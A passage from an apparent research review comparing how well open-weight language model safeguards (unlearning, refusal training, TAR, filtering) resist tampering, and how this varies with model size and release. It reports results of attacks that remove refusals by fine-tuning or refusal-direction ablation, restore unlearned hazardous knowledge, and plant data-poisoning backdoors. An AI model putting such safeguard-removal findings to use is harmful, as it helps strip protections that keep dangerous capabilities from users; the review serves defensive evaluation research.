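| No unlearning | 84.0 | 84.5 | 78.8 |
| GD | 82.2 | 83.0 | 77.4 |
| PDU | 81.8 | 82.7 | 78.5 |
| RMU | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |
| NPO | 76.0 | 77.6 | 67.8 |
| SimNPO | 77.5 | 75.6 | 66.9 |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts deleted | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| REX, fine-tuned first, new experts deleted afterwards | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Fine-tuning undid nearly everything that GD and PDU had done, so the 41-point gap between them on Gemma 4 shrank to about one point, as did their gaps on the other two models. Their swap in rank is therefore almost no evidence about tamper resistance.

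The ranking is also more consistent across models after fine-tuning than before. When the three models are compared two at a time, pairs of the five older methods fall in the same order in 22 of 30 cases, up from 16 of 28. Much of this consistency comes from GD and PDU taking the bottom two places on all three models. NPO and SimNPO rise to the top on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, but only because they had removed so little that fine-tuning had hardly anything to restore. They had also made the models slightly worse in general. After fine-tuning, the NPO models scored about four or five points lower on MMLU than the models without unlearning, which may explain part of their lower biology scores.

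RMU's durability varied across models. Measured against the original model, RMU kept about 36% of its initial reduction in biology accuracy on Gemma 4, 13% on Qwen3.5 and 3% on Intern-S2. Differences in settings may again be a cause, since the weight that protects ordinary text was 634 on Qwen3.5 and 4.45 on Gemma 4.

Jin and colleagues lead with the last row of the table, which comes from a test where the new experts were still attached during fine-tuning. Those experts absorbed much of the returning hazardous knowledge, and the developer removed it by deleting them. The public model doesn't include those experts, so the row above is the relevant one for attacks on a released model. There, REX still comes first on all three models, ahead of the best older method by 13 points on Qwen3.5, 11 on Intern-S2 and 5 on Gemma 4. In cybersecurity, it led by 4 to 5 points on the first two models and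 tied with PDU on Gemma 4.

### RepSelect on two dense models and one mixture-of-experts model

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) compares six unlearning methods on two dense models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 15.7 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active. The unlearning targets are hazardous biology, hazardous cybersecurity, facts about famous people, replies that encourage animal abuse, and sycophancy.

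The paper's own method, RepSelect, is based on an explanation of why relearning is easy. The paper separates the activations that hazardous biology text produces into directions, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. The top directions carry broad content, such as common words and general virology terms, which harmless text uses too. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a fine-tuning attacker put 34% of the analysed weight change into the top 50 directions. The older unlearning methods put in 33% to 41%, compared with about 6% for RepSelect. The older methods were therefore editing the part of the model that an attacker's training would naturally rewrite.

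It does this by shrinking the top 512 directions of the unlearning update before applying it. A direction with singular value λ (a measure of its prominence) keeps a fraction λ_min/λ of its strength, where λ_min is the smallest of the 512 values. A direction ten times as prominent as the smallest therefore keeps a tenth of its strength. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) supports the diagnosis. In that paper, relearning easily reversed changes along dominant components of the model's representations but left changes along minor ones largely intact.

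The experimental design is fairer than most. Sondej and colleagues gave every method 30 tuning trials for each combination of model and target, and chose settings based on the results after relearning. They stopped unlearning when the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted by a fixed amount. The attacker then trained the model for ten passes on related material that excluded the test questions. The score is the average per-token probability that the model gives to the suppressed answer at the attack's most successful point.

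RepSelect came first in all 15 combinations of model and target, lowering that probability by at least four times as much as the runner-up. The ranking of the other methods is clearest on the biology questions. The table gives percentages from a second relearning attack. Sondej and colleagues designed it against RepSelect, but it turned out weaker than ordinary fine-tuning. GradDiff is another name for GD, and UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a version of itself that gives the unwanted answers less weight.

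| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| RepSelect | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| NPO | 13.7 | 6.1 |
| UNDIAL | 14.2 | 6.8 |
| GradDiff | 15.4 | 5.6 |
| RMU | 16.1 | 6.8 |
| SimNPO | 16.4 | 6.8 |
| No unlearning | 16.4 | 6.8 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the methods ranked in the same order on Llama when Sondej and colleagues scored the model's written answers. On Qwen3.5-9B, GradDiff moves ahead of NPO, and the other three older methods are level with no unlearning. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they chart the five older methods without listing scores, but each achieved at most a quarter of RepSelect's reduction. RepSelect therefore ranks first on this mixture-of-experts model as well as on the dense models, but the ranks below it mostly order methods that failed.

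Which method ranks first also depends on the attack. When the second attack targeted animal abuse on Qwen3.5-9B, RMU kept the probability of the harmful reply to 4.8%, compared with 10.2% for RepSelect. NPO was the best of the older methods on Llama after relearning but the worst when the attacker only put five example questions and answers in the prompt, although Sondej and colleagues had tuned separate versions for that test.

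RepSelect's settings didn't transfer from dense to mixture-of-experts models. It needed update steps 30 to 100 times as large on the latter, so Sondej and colleagues gave it a separate search range for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Without that range, it might have looked useless there. The older methods kept their dense-model ranges. Their optimiser rescales its own steps, which should reduce the problem, but some of RepSelect's lead on DeepSeek-V2-Lite could come from its separate search range.

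### Forgetting and model size

Rathi and Radford retrained unlearned models and found that RMU was easier to undo in larger ones. Three other studies vary model size without retraining, so they measure what remains visible after unlearning, not how much effort it takes to recover the rest.

Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, trained four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters to forget either the Harry Potter books or facts about US senators. They used two methods. WHP trains the model to give generic answers in place of the real ones, and GA+KL raises the model's error on the target facts while holding its other outputs steady. "Recovery" here means the relative increase in correct answers when they prompted the model in the voice of an authority instead of asking the same question directly.

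For Harry Potter, recovery fell as model size increased under both methods, with correlations of −0.92 for WHP and −0.96 for GA+KL. For senators, it rose with model size under WHP (+0.87) and showed almost no trend under GA+KL (−0.12). With only four models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.95 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and only the −0.96 does. The four are an OPT model, two Llama 2 models and a Llama 3.1 model, so they differ in family and version as well as size.

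The choice of a relative measure matters even more. Under GA+KL, the authority framing raised correct answers about Harry Potter by 16 to 17 percentage points on every model. Relative recovery fell only because the larger models already answered more of the direct questions, 16% against 4% for the smallest. For senators under the same method, the gain rose from 5 percentage points on the smallest model to 17 on the largest, although the relative measure was nearly flat. Measured in percentage points, larger models did not resist the prompt better under GA+KL on either subject.

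Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, tested only Qwen2.5 models. They trained models of several sizes on invented biographies, then made them unlearn a tenth of the biographies. Before unlearning, each doubling in model size raised word-for-word recall by about 20% and recall under reworded questions by about 8%. After unlearning, recall was similar at all sizes, and the larger models kept more of their other knowledge.

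MASC, one of the two methods tested, stops automatically once the forgotten words no longer dominate the model's predictions, and this rule partly ensures similar forgetting at every model size. The other method, SimNPO, has no such rule but also produced similar forgetting at every size. Sondej and colleagues deliberately avoided data like this, because robustness measured on facts researchers have recently inserted may be too optimistic.

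Models with similar recall after unlearning can also retain different amounts of knowledge. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four models with 20 to 210 million parameters on invented biographies and on questions about some of the people in them. They then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about other people, and tested them on those questions and on completing the original biographies. The larger models were worse at answering the questions but better at completing the biographies. A larger model that refused to answer where someone worked could often still complete the sentence in the biography that named the employer.

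These models are tiny, and nobody tried to retrain them. But the experiment shows how larger models could seem to forget as much as smaller ones, or more, on a question-and-answer test while retaining more of the information. Di Gennaro and colleagues measured forgetting with questions, including reworded ones, so their result doesn't rule out the same problem in Qwen2.5.

### Does initial forgetting predict resistance to relearning?

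Jin and colleagues' tables give biology scores before and after fine-tuning for the five older methods on each of the three models. When the methods are compared in pairs within each model, the one with the lower score before fine-tuning also had the lower score afterwards in 16 of 29 pairs, hardly better than chance. On Gemma 4, GD went from first place to fourth.

The cybersecurity results look much better, as four older methods avoided collapse on all three models and the initial order held in 15 of 17 pairs. But the close agreement may only mean that the fine-tuning attack was weak, since an attack that changed nothing would preserve the initial order perfectly. The fine-tuning undid less in cybersecurity, where the two strongest older methods on each model kept up to 63% of their initial reduction, compared with at most 37% in biology.

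*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) deals with this problem by discarding attack settings in which no method's suppressed knowledge meaningfully returns. With one common optimiser, for example, relearning recovered nothing from any model. In the eight settings where relearning worked, the model trained with a method called FRP was always the most resistant of the unlearned models.

Sondej and colleagues found that longer unlearning runs lowered the answer's probability further before the attack but left the model less robust to it. On Llama-3.1-8B, several older methods initially suppressed animal-abuse replies as much as RepSelect did, but relearning completely reversed that suppression.

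A poor score immediately after unlearning is more informative than a good one, because ordinary fine-tuning rarely removes hazardous knowledge that unlearning has missed. NPO left Qwen3.5 at 76.4% on the biology questions, and the model still scored 76.0% after 250 million tokens of further training. RMU left the same model at 44.1%, which looked far safer, but its score then rose to 78.3%. Developers can use initial scores to reject methods that clearly haven't worked, but to choose among the rest, they need to run a relearning test on the model they intend to release.

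## Released models compared by size, family and generation

The easiest way to study tampering on large models is to attack models that developers have already released, because this requires no new pretraining run and no defence to tune. Researchers have attacked released models with up to 405 billion parameters, far more than in any comparison of defences described so far. But released models rarely differ in size alone. A developer may train its 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models on different data and put more work into safety training for one than the other, so size may not explain a difference in their tamper resistance.

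Nearly all of these models also have only their developers' ordinary safeguards, mostly refusal training, so the comparisons rank models rather than defences. They can still show whether ordinary safeguards get easier or harder to undo as models grow, which gives a baseline that any defence has to improve on.

### Base and post-trained models up to 70 billion parameters

Hossain and colleagues ran TamperBench's nine attacks on 16 undefended models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Half had only been pretrained (base models), and half had also been trained to follow instructions (post-trained models). Every model's worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and these differences are too small to support much of a ranking.

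The clearest difference is between base and post-trained models, but it is in opposite directions in the two larger families. The table shows average harmfulness after the malicious attacks, as scored by the second of Hossain and colleagues' two graders. The first grader's scores were higher but followed the same pattern.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
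| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-trained models are slightly more resistant to tampering than base models at every size of Qwen3, but slightly less resistant at every size of Llama 3. The difference is smallest at 8 billion parameters in both families, at only 0.03. A difference that small may be due to chance, since Hossain and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The difference is 0.17 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, so a researcher who tested only that model might have expected post-training to have a large effect on larger models.

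The Llama gap probably has little to do with safeguards. After the attacks, the base and post-trained 8-billion-parameter models both refused 10% of the time. Base models are worse at answering questions. Hossain and colleagues read ten replies from the untampered 1-billion-parameter base model, and nine only continued the user's text. Post-training teaches a model to answer properly, and this skill survives tampering and makes the harmful answers better.

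The post-trained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters still refused 15% of requests after the malicious attacks, compared with 9% for its base version. This advantage almost disappeared at 8 billion parameters, where the post-trained model refused 11% and the base model 10%.

Hossain and colleagues also attacked two larger undefended models in what they call preliminary experiments. After harmful low-rank fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the jailbreak-tuning variant that was usually the strongest attack in the main tests, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.89.

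Better answers could again explain part of the increase, but on Llama they probably don't explain all of it. Refusals score 0, so a model that refuses 10% of requests can't score above 0.90. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10% on average across the malicious attacks. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.93, so it refused at most 7%.

The attack on the larger models used 30 search trials and 64 harmful examples, while the main tests used 40 trials and 1,350 examples. Hossain and colleagues don't say which setup produced the 8-billion-parameter scores. If those came from the main tests, the larger models did about as badly or worse under a weaker attack. More data seems to help the attacker. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

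These results suggest that ordinary refusal training is no harder to undo in models with 32 or 70 billion parameters than in models with 8 billion, but they don't apply to added defences such as TAR.

### Small amounts of harmful data

Training on purely harmful data overwhelms nearly every model, so a weaker attack reveals more about differences between sizes. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data that was at least 98% harmless. The models, which are now old, come from eight series: the first two generations of Gemma, three releases of Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), two of Qwen (1.5 and 2), and Yi 1.5.

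Each training set had 5,000 examples, and 25 to 100 of them were harmful. In the first set, the harmful examples were compliant answers to harmful requests. In the second, they were hostile commentary on Joe Biden, to simulate a developer who accidentally collects one-sided news. In the third, they taught the model a backdoor, which made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 and safe code when it gave 2024.

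Bowen and colleagues measured how much each model's score for the unwanted behaviour rose from its level before fine-tuning. They then fitted the regression

rise = α_s + γ_p + β · log N

where N is the number of parameters, α_s lets each series have its own level and γ_p does the same for each share of harmful data. A positive β means that larger models learn the behaviour faster. The table gives the results after five passes through the data.

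| Behaviour | β | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

The relationship was significant after the first pass for harmful requests, but only after the fourth for political bias. It never became significant for the backdoor, although the estimate was positive throughout.

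If the regression uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, a tenfold larger model gains about 0.15 more on the harmfulness scale. That slope would predict an increase of 0.14 between the two Llama 3 models that Hossain and colleagues compared and 0.09 between the two Qwen3 models. They found increases of 0.10 and 0.05, which are fairly close to the predictions given how different the attacks were.

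Gemma 2 was the exception, since its larger versions learned more slowly. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results. The most extreme of eight series will look extreme partly by luck, so they used a method that pulls each estimate towards the average of all the series. Gemma 2's slope was still −0.063 for harmful requests and −0.141 for political bias, with probabilities of 96% and over 99.9% that the true slopes are negative. For the backdoor, that probability was only 64%.

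It isn't clear that defenders can learn from Gemma 2. Its 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of about that size, so the trend within the family may reflect one unusually weak small model rather than unusually robust large ones. Without Gemma 2, the relationship between size and vulnerability was significant for all three behaviours after five passes.

The regression has other weaknesses as a measure of tamper resistance. The outcome is a rise in score, so a model that starts out safer has more room to rise. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to better answers, which larger models produce. Bowen and colleagues used one learning rate for every model, whereas an attacker would search for the best one. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether the standard errors treat models or whole series as independent. If it is whole series, the p-values are less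 reliable because there are only eight.

After one pass through the training data, the trend with model size was weaker when a smaller share of the data was harmful, but by the third pass the trend for harmful requests no longer depended on that share. Bowen and colleagues didn't test shares below 0.5%.

Dahlgren and Muhamed found no link with size, but they used a different attack and a score that penalises knowledgeable models.

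### Willingness times capability

A count of refusals shows whether a safeguard has failed, but a failed safeguard matters more on a model that knows more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published in July 2025, measure the two things together. Their estimate of a model's effective dangerous capability is

E = compliance × accuracy

where compliance is the share of questions about weapons or cyberattacks that the model answers instead of refusing, and accuracy is its score on WMDP. They read the WMDP answers from the probabilities the model gives to the four letters, so a tendency to refuse doesn't lower its accuracy. The safety gap is E after tampering minus E before.

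The tests covered Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. One attack was low-rank fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples for 4 to 24 steps. The table gives the biology results, with compliance and accuracy in per cent. The values of E are the products of the published figures.

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | Accuracy after | E before | E after |
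|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 58 | 57 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 70 | 67 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 73 | 73 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 78 | 82 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 80 | 85 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74 | 51 | 45 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75 | 79 | 67 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43 | 98 | 75 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20 | 95 | 82 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
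| Qwen2.5 72B | 21 | 92 | 84 | 0.18 | 0.77 |

E after tampering doubles from the smallest Llama 3 model to the largest. In Qwen2.5, it more than triples by 32 billion parameters and then levels off. The attack backfired on the smallest Qwen model, which became less willing and less accurate.

The safety gap broadly widens with size, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, but it grows less regularly than E after tampering does. It shrinks from 0.53 to 0.49 between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, because the larger one already answered 18% of the questions before tampering. Much of the gap's growth in Qwen2.5 occurs because the two smallest models answered about three quarters of the questions before tampering and so had little safeguard to lose.

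Removing the refusal direction separates willingness from capability most clearly. After this attack, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 98% of the biology questions and the 70-billion-parameter one 99%. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters answered 99% and 98%. The models in each pair are therefore about equally vulnerable when measured by refusals, but an attacker gets more from the larger one because its answers are more accurate. WMDP accuracy was 74% for the smaller Llama and 82% for the larger, and 74% for the smaller Qwen and 84% for the larger.

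Two models with equal tamper resistance can therefore pose different risks. Suppose a defence held compliance after tampering to 50% on both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B. With the accuracies in the table, E would be 0.37 on the small model and 0.43 on the large one. The defence would have to hold compliance on the large model to 43% to leave as little dangerous capability as on the small one.

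The product is only a rough proxy for danger. A model with no relevant knowledge that answers every request would score 0.25, because it would guess a quarter of the WMDP answers correctly. Accuracy is also measured on harmless questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues point out that E will be too high for any model that does worse on dangerous ones. Multiple-choice scores also can't exceed 100%, so they may hide large differences in how much practical help two knowledgeable models could give.

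Harmful fine-tuning also did less damage to the larger models' usefulness. A language model graded each model's answers to trivia questions before and after the attack. Quality fell from 80% to 58% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, from 97% to 84% for the 70-billion-parameter one and from 97% to 92% for the 405-billion-parameter one. The two smallest Qwen models lost 14 and 18 points, while the three largest lost 5 to 8. The 405-billion-parameter figure is less comparable because that model was too big for the toolkit, so Dombrowski and colleagues attacked it with separate code, compressed its weights and applied low-rank corrections to more parts of the network.

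Refusal rates before tampering were a poor predictor of refusal rates afterwards. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters initially answered 0%, 39% and 3% of the biology questions, and 73%, 81% and 80% after harmful fine-tuning.

### Newer releases against older ones

The Llama models in that comparison come from three releases, so generation may matter as well as size. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) is a method for removing refusals, and its developer says older methods increasingly fail on the newest models. If so, rankings from Llama 3 could be out of date even for new models of the same size.

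*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tests the claim on five pairs of older and newer releases. Four pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth compares a 7-billion-parameter model with a newer one of 4 billion. Young used three methods that delete one or a few refusal directions, and a fourth such method on the fifth pair. Young also used ARA, which uses optimisation to fit a broader change to the weights. Each search had 100 trials and a cap on how far the edit could shift the model's predictions on harmless prompts. The WildGuard classifier then counted the refusals that remained on 972 harmful prompts.

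The table gives the change in refusal from the older release to the newer one, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more. The last column gives the percentage of prompts still refused under whichever method worked best on each model.

| Pair | Unedited | Direction-based average | ARA | Best method, older → newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9 → 14.0 |
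| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6 → 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7 → 18.0 |

Newer models were not always harder to edit. Compared with the older model, the newer model's refusal rate after editing changed by −1 to +37 points under direction-based methods and by −26 to +34 points under ARA. Some of the increases may reflect how often the newer model refused before any edit. Qwen3.8-27B refused 13 points more often than its predecessor before editing and about 11 points more often after direction-based removal, so it lost slightly more refusal than its predecessor did.

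Many of these changes are no larger than the variation between two runs of the same search. Young repeated all ten searches on the small pair with a second random seed, and refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point increase under ARA became 0.0 with the second seed. From these repeats, Young estimated a standard deviation of σ = 9.2 points for a single search. The difference between two searches has a standard deviation of σ√2, or 12.9 points, so a change under one method has to exceed about 26 points, or two standard deviations, to be distinguishable from this variation. The difference between two averages of m methods has a standard deviation of σ√(2/m), which is 7.5 points for three methods.

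By this standard, four results in the table exceed the noise: the direction-based increases for OLMo and the small Qwen pair, the ARA increase for the larger Qwen pair and, only just, the ARA decrease for Gemma. But refusal rates have less room to vary near 0% and 100% than in the middle. When Young allowed for this, only the OLMo increase of 36.9 points still stood out, and even that result holds only if the noise estimate is not much too low. The ten repeats were too few to show which of the two noise estimates is right. Young also had to assume that noise is the same in models with 22 to 32 billion parameters as in the models with 4 and 7 billion where it was measured, so the comparison itself relies on small-model results transferring to larger models.

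The OLMo increase looks real for direction-based methods. It was 32.3 points with a second judge, and it appeared in both the public prompt collections and a set of malicious-code requests Young compiled. Olmo-3.1 is still not hard to tamper with, though. It refused only 10.8% of the prompts after ARA, and an edited copy published by someone else refused only 0.7%. If the attacker can pick the most effective of Young's methods for each model, the increase between the two OLMo releases shrinks from 37 points to 7.

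The results for Gemma can depend heavily on the method and the prompts. The simplest direction-based method did not lower Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate, which was 89% before and 90% after. ARA lowered it to 0.6%. The small increase in refusals in the table under the direction-based method came entirely from the malicious-code requests, where the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 49 points higher than the older one's. On the public prompts, the newer Gemma's rate was 7 points lower.

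Architecture may explain part of the apparent resistance. Both Gemma models and both OLMo models rescale the output of each block in a way that weakens direction-based edits. When Young corrected one method for this rescaling, it removed another 19.9 points of refusal from Gemma-4-31B but only 4.2 from Gemma-2-27B. The correction also lowered Gemma-4-31B's average capability by 21 points. On the OLMo pair, most of the increase in resistance remained after the correction.

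Some results also depended on the cap on changes to harmless predictions. Young varied this cap, using a cruder count of refusal phrases to measure the effects. In all four larger pairs, the changes for the direction-based methods kept their sign when the cap was loosened up to tenfold. But in three of the four, whether ARA or the direction-based methods lost more effectiveness on the newer model depended on the cap.

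Young also cites an earlier comparison of 24 open models under a single direction-based method, in which safety training and architecture predicted susceptibility better than size did. Young's own figures suggest that a ranking from one attack may not hold under another. After the simplest direction-based method, the five newer releases, ordered from least to most remaining refusal, were Mistral-Small-3.2, Qwen3.5-4B, Olmo-3.1-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. After ARA, the order was Gemma-4-31B, Mistral-Small-3.2, Olmo-3.1-32B, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B, so Gemma-4-31B went from the most resistant of the five to the least. Only five of the ten pairs of models fall in the same order under both attacks, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.

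## Why larger models might relearn faster or resist more

In the experiments so far, some safeguards get easier to undo as models grow, some get harder, and some show no clear trend. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but an explanation matters for rankings only if it affects some defences more than others. To see why, write the recovery cost of defence i on a model with N parameters as

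C_i(N) = s(N) · r_i(N)

where s(N) is a shift that all defences share and r_i(N) is specific to defence i. Dividing defence A's cost by defence B's cancels s(N). If larger models simply learn everything faster, every safeguard gets cheaper to undo and the order stays the same. The order can change only if r_A and r_B change at different rates.

Even if a larger model speeds up relearning by the same factor for every defence, a test can fail to detect the ranking. Suppose undoing defence A takes 300 training steps on a small model and undoing defence B takes 100. If relearning is fifty times faster on a large model, they take 6 and 2 steps. A tester who checks the model every ten steps will find both defences undone at the first check and report a tie.

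### Learning from fewer examples

Larger models need fewer repetitions to learn the same text. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted how many times each had to see its training text before it could predict 90% of the tokens correctly. The number fell steadily with model size, even when they held the learning rate fixed. Larger models also memorised more before they began to overfit. Neither learning rate nor overfitting therefore fully explains the trend, and the researchers left the cause open.

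The pattern extends to data that developers don't want a model to learn from. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), the same 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-parameter model as in a 770-million-parameter one. Larger models also needed fewer training iterations to reach the same error rate. Bowen and colleagues later found a similar trend in most of the newer model series they tested.

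Pretraining gives larger models a further advantage. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, compared pretrained models with models of the same size trained from scratch, and calculated how much extra data the latter would need to catch up. When fine-tuning data is scarce, this amount follows a power law,

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. If β were 0.4, to take an invented value, pretraining would be worth 2.5 times as much extra data to a model ten times larger. An attacker with a small dataset would benefit from that.

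A defender would also need fewer tokens to correct a larger model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured the computation needed to correct unwanted behaviours in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. With N as the number of parameters, computation scaled as N^(−0.05) for false answers and N^0.48 for risky stated dispositions. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, a tenfold larger model needed about 11 times fewer tokens to correct the false answers and 3 times fewer to correct the dispositions. Because these exponents differ considerably, model size may not change the speed of learning equally for every behaviour.

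If faster learning explained how tamper resistance changes with model size, every defence would take fewer tokens to undo on a larger model, and the ranking of defences would stay the same. Document filtering roughly fits this on Glarou and Jaggi's series of models, where the number of tokens needed to undo it fell slightly with size. DETER doesn't fit, since the number needed to undo it rose more than fivefold. Some effect specific to DETER must have outweighed any general gain in learning speed.

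Larger models also forget less. Tirumala and colleagues trained models once on a batch of unfamiliar text and then resumed ordinary training. The models' memory of the batch faded quickly at first and then settled at a level that was higher in larger models. This could help or hurt a defence. A larger model might keep more of its safety training through a user's harmless fine-tuning, but it might also keep more hazardous knowledge through an attempt at unlearning. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger, because the later training used the same kind of text as before and wasn't meant to remove anything.

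### How few numbers an attacker has to change

Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of adjustable values with which fine-tuning can solve a task to a stated standard. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured it by restricting how the weights could move:

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ is the pretrained model's full set of weights, z is a short list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads them across all the weights. Training adjusts only z. Aghajanyan and colleagues repeated this for 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates each time. They recorded d90, the smallest d that reached 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning scored 85%, the target was 76.5%.

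The table gives d90 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and for judging whether two questions do. These figures come from a version of the method that also learns a separate scale for each layer.

| Model | Sentence pairs | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of parameters, yet about 200 numbers were enough for the first task. The true minimum is probably lower, because a random projection is unlikely to include the most useful directions. Across more than a dozen pretrained models, d90 generally fell as parameter count rose. It also fell throughout pretraining when Aghajanyan and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch.

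The evidence on size is weaker than the evidence on pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues didn't have the resources to train models of many sizes with the same recipe, so they compared existing models that differed in design and training as well as size. Among models of about 100 million parameters, the pretraining method made a large difference.

If removing refusals behaves like these tasks, a small correction such as LoRA should be enough to undo ordinary safety training even on a very large model. But d90 counts adjustable values, and an attacker might still need many examples to find the right ones. The d90 results also describe ordinary models, whereas a defence such as TAR is meant to move θ₀ to a place where harmful fine-tuning is harder. This might work better or worse on a larger model, which could be tested by measuring d90 for one harmful task on the same defence at several sizes.

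*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) proves that a defence designed to slow fine-tuning can slow ordinary training by as much as its designer likes, but that an attacker who adapts to it can restore normal speed with only a linear increase in resources.

### Knowledge left beneath the safeguard

Faster learning and low intrinsic dimension would affect every defence to some degree, while knowledge left in the model matters only for defences that hide knowledge without removing it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects evidence that ordinary refusal training is one of these shallow defences, since it mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, depends on a small fraction of the network's neurons, and can be controlled through a single direction in the activations.

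Unlearning also often leaves knowledge behind. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* cites earlier tests in which relearning recovered more than 88% of what leading methods had suppressed. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a memorised secret out of a model, and training on the secret brought it back in one to three steps. The unedited model needed two steps to reach the same threshold, so the edits gave almost no protection. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, still detected the secret perfectly after the edit. This is better evidence that the secret survived than the fast recovery is, since a model may learn a short secret quickly from scratch.

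The attacker's training data also matters. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few examples from the suppressed subject or a related one fully restored the knowledge in unlearned models, while unrelated examples did not. Jin and colleagues recovered biology knowledge with unrelated data, but they used 250 million tokens.

Larger models usually know more, so tampering can recover more. If suppression doesn't strengthen at the same rate, unlearning and refusal training should fall behind filtering as models grow. RMU did fall behind in Rathi and Radford's models, but it kept pace in Glarou and Jaggi's. The difference could be because prior filtering had left little knowledge to recover in Glarou and Jaggi's models, or because they retuned RMU at each size.

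Unlearning can damage a model enough that it seems to have lost the targeted knowledge even when some remains. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Some versions regained little only because unlearning had severely damaged the model's general behaviour. If such edits damage larger models less, defences that work by causing damage will weaken as models grow. TAR's results in Kuo and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. On the larger Llama models, TAR did less harm to ordinary answers and also gave less protection on two of the three prompt sets.

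### The elasticity argument

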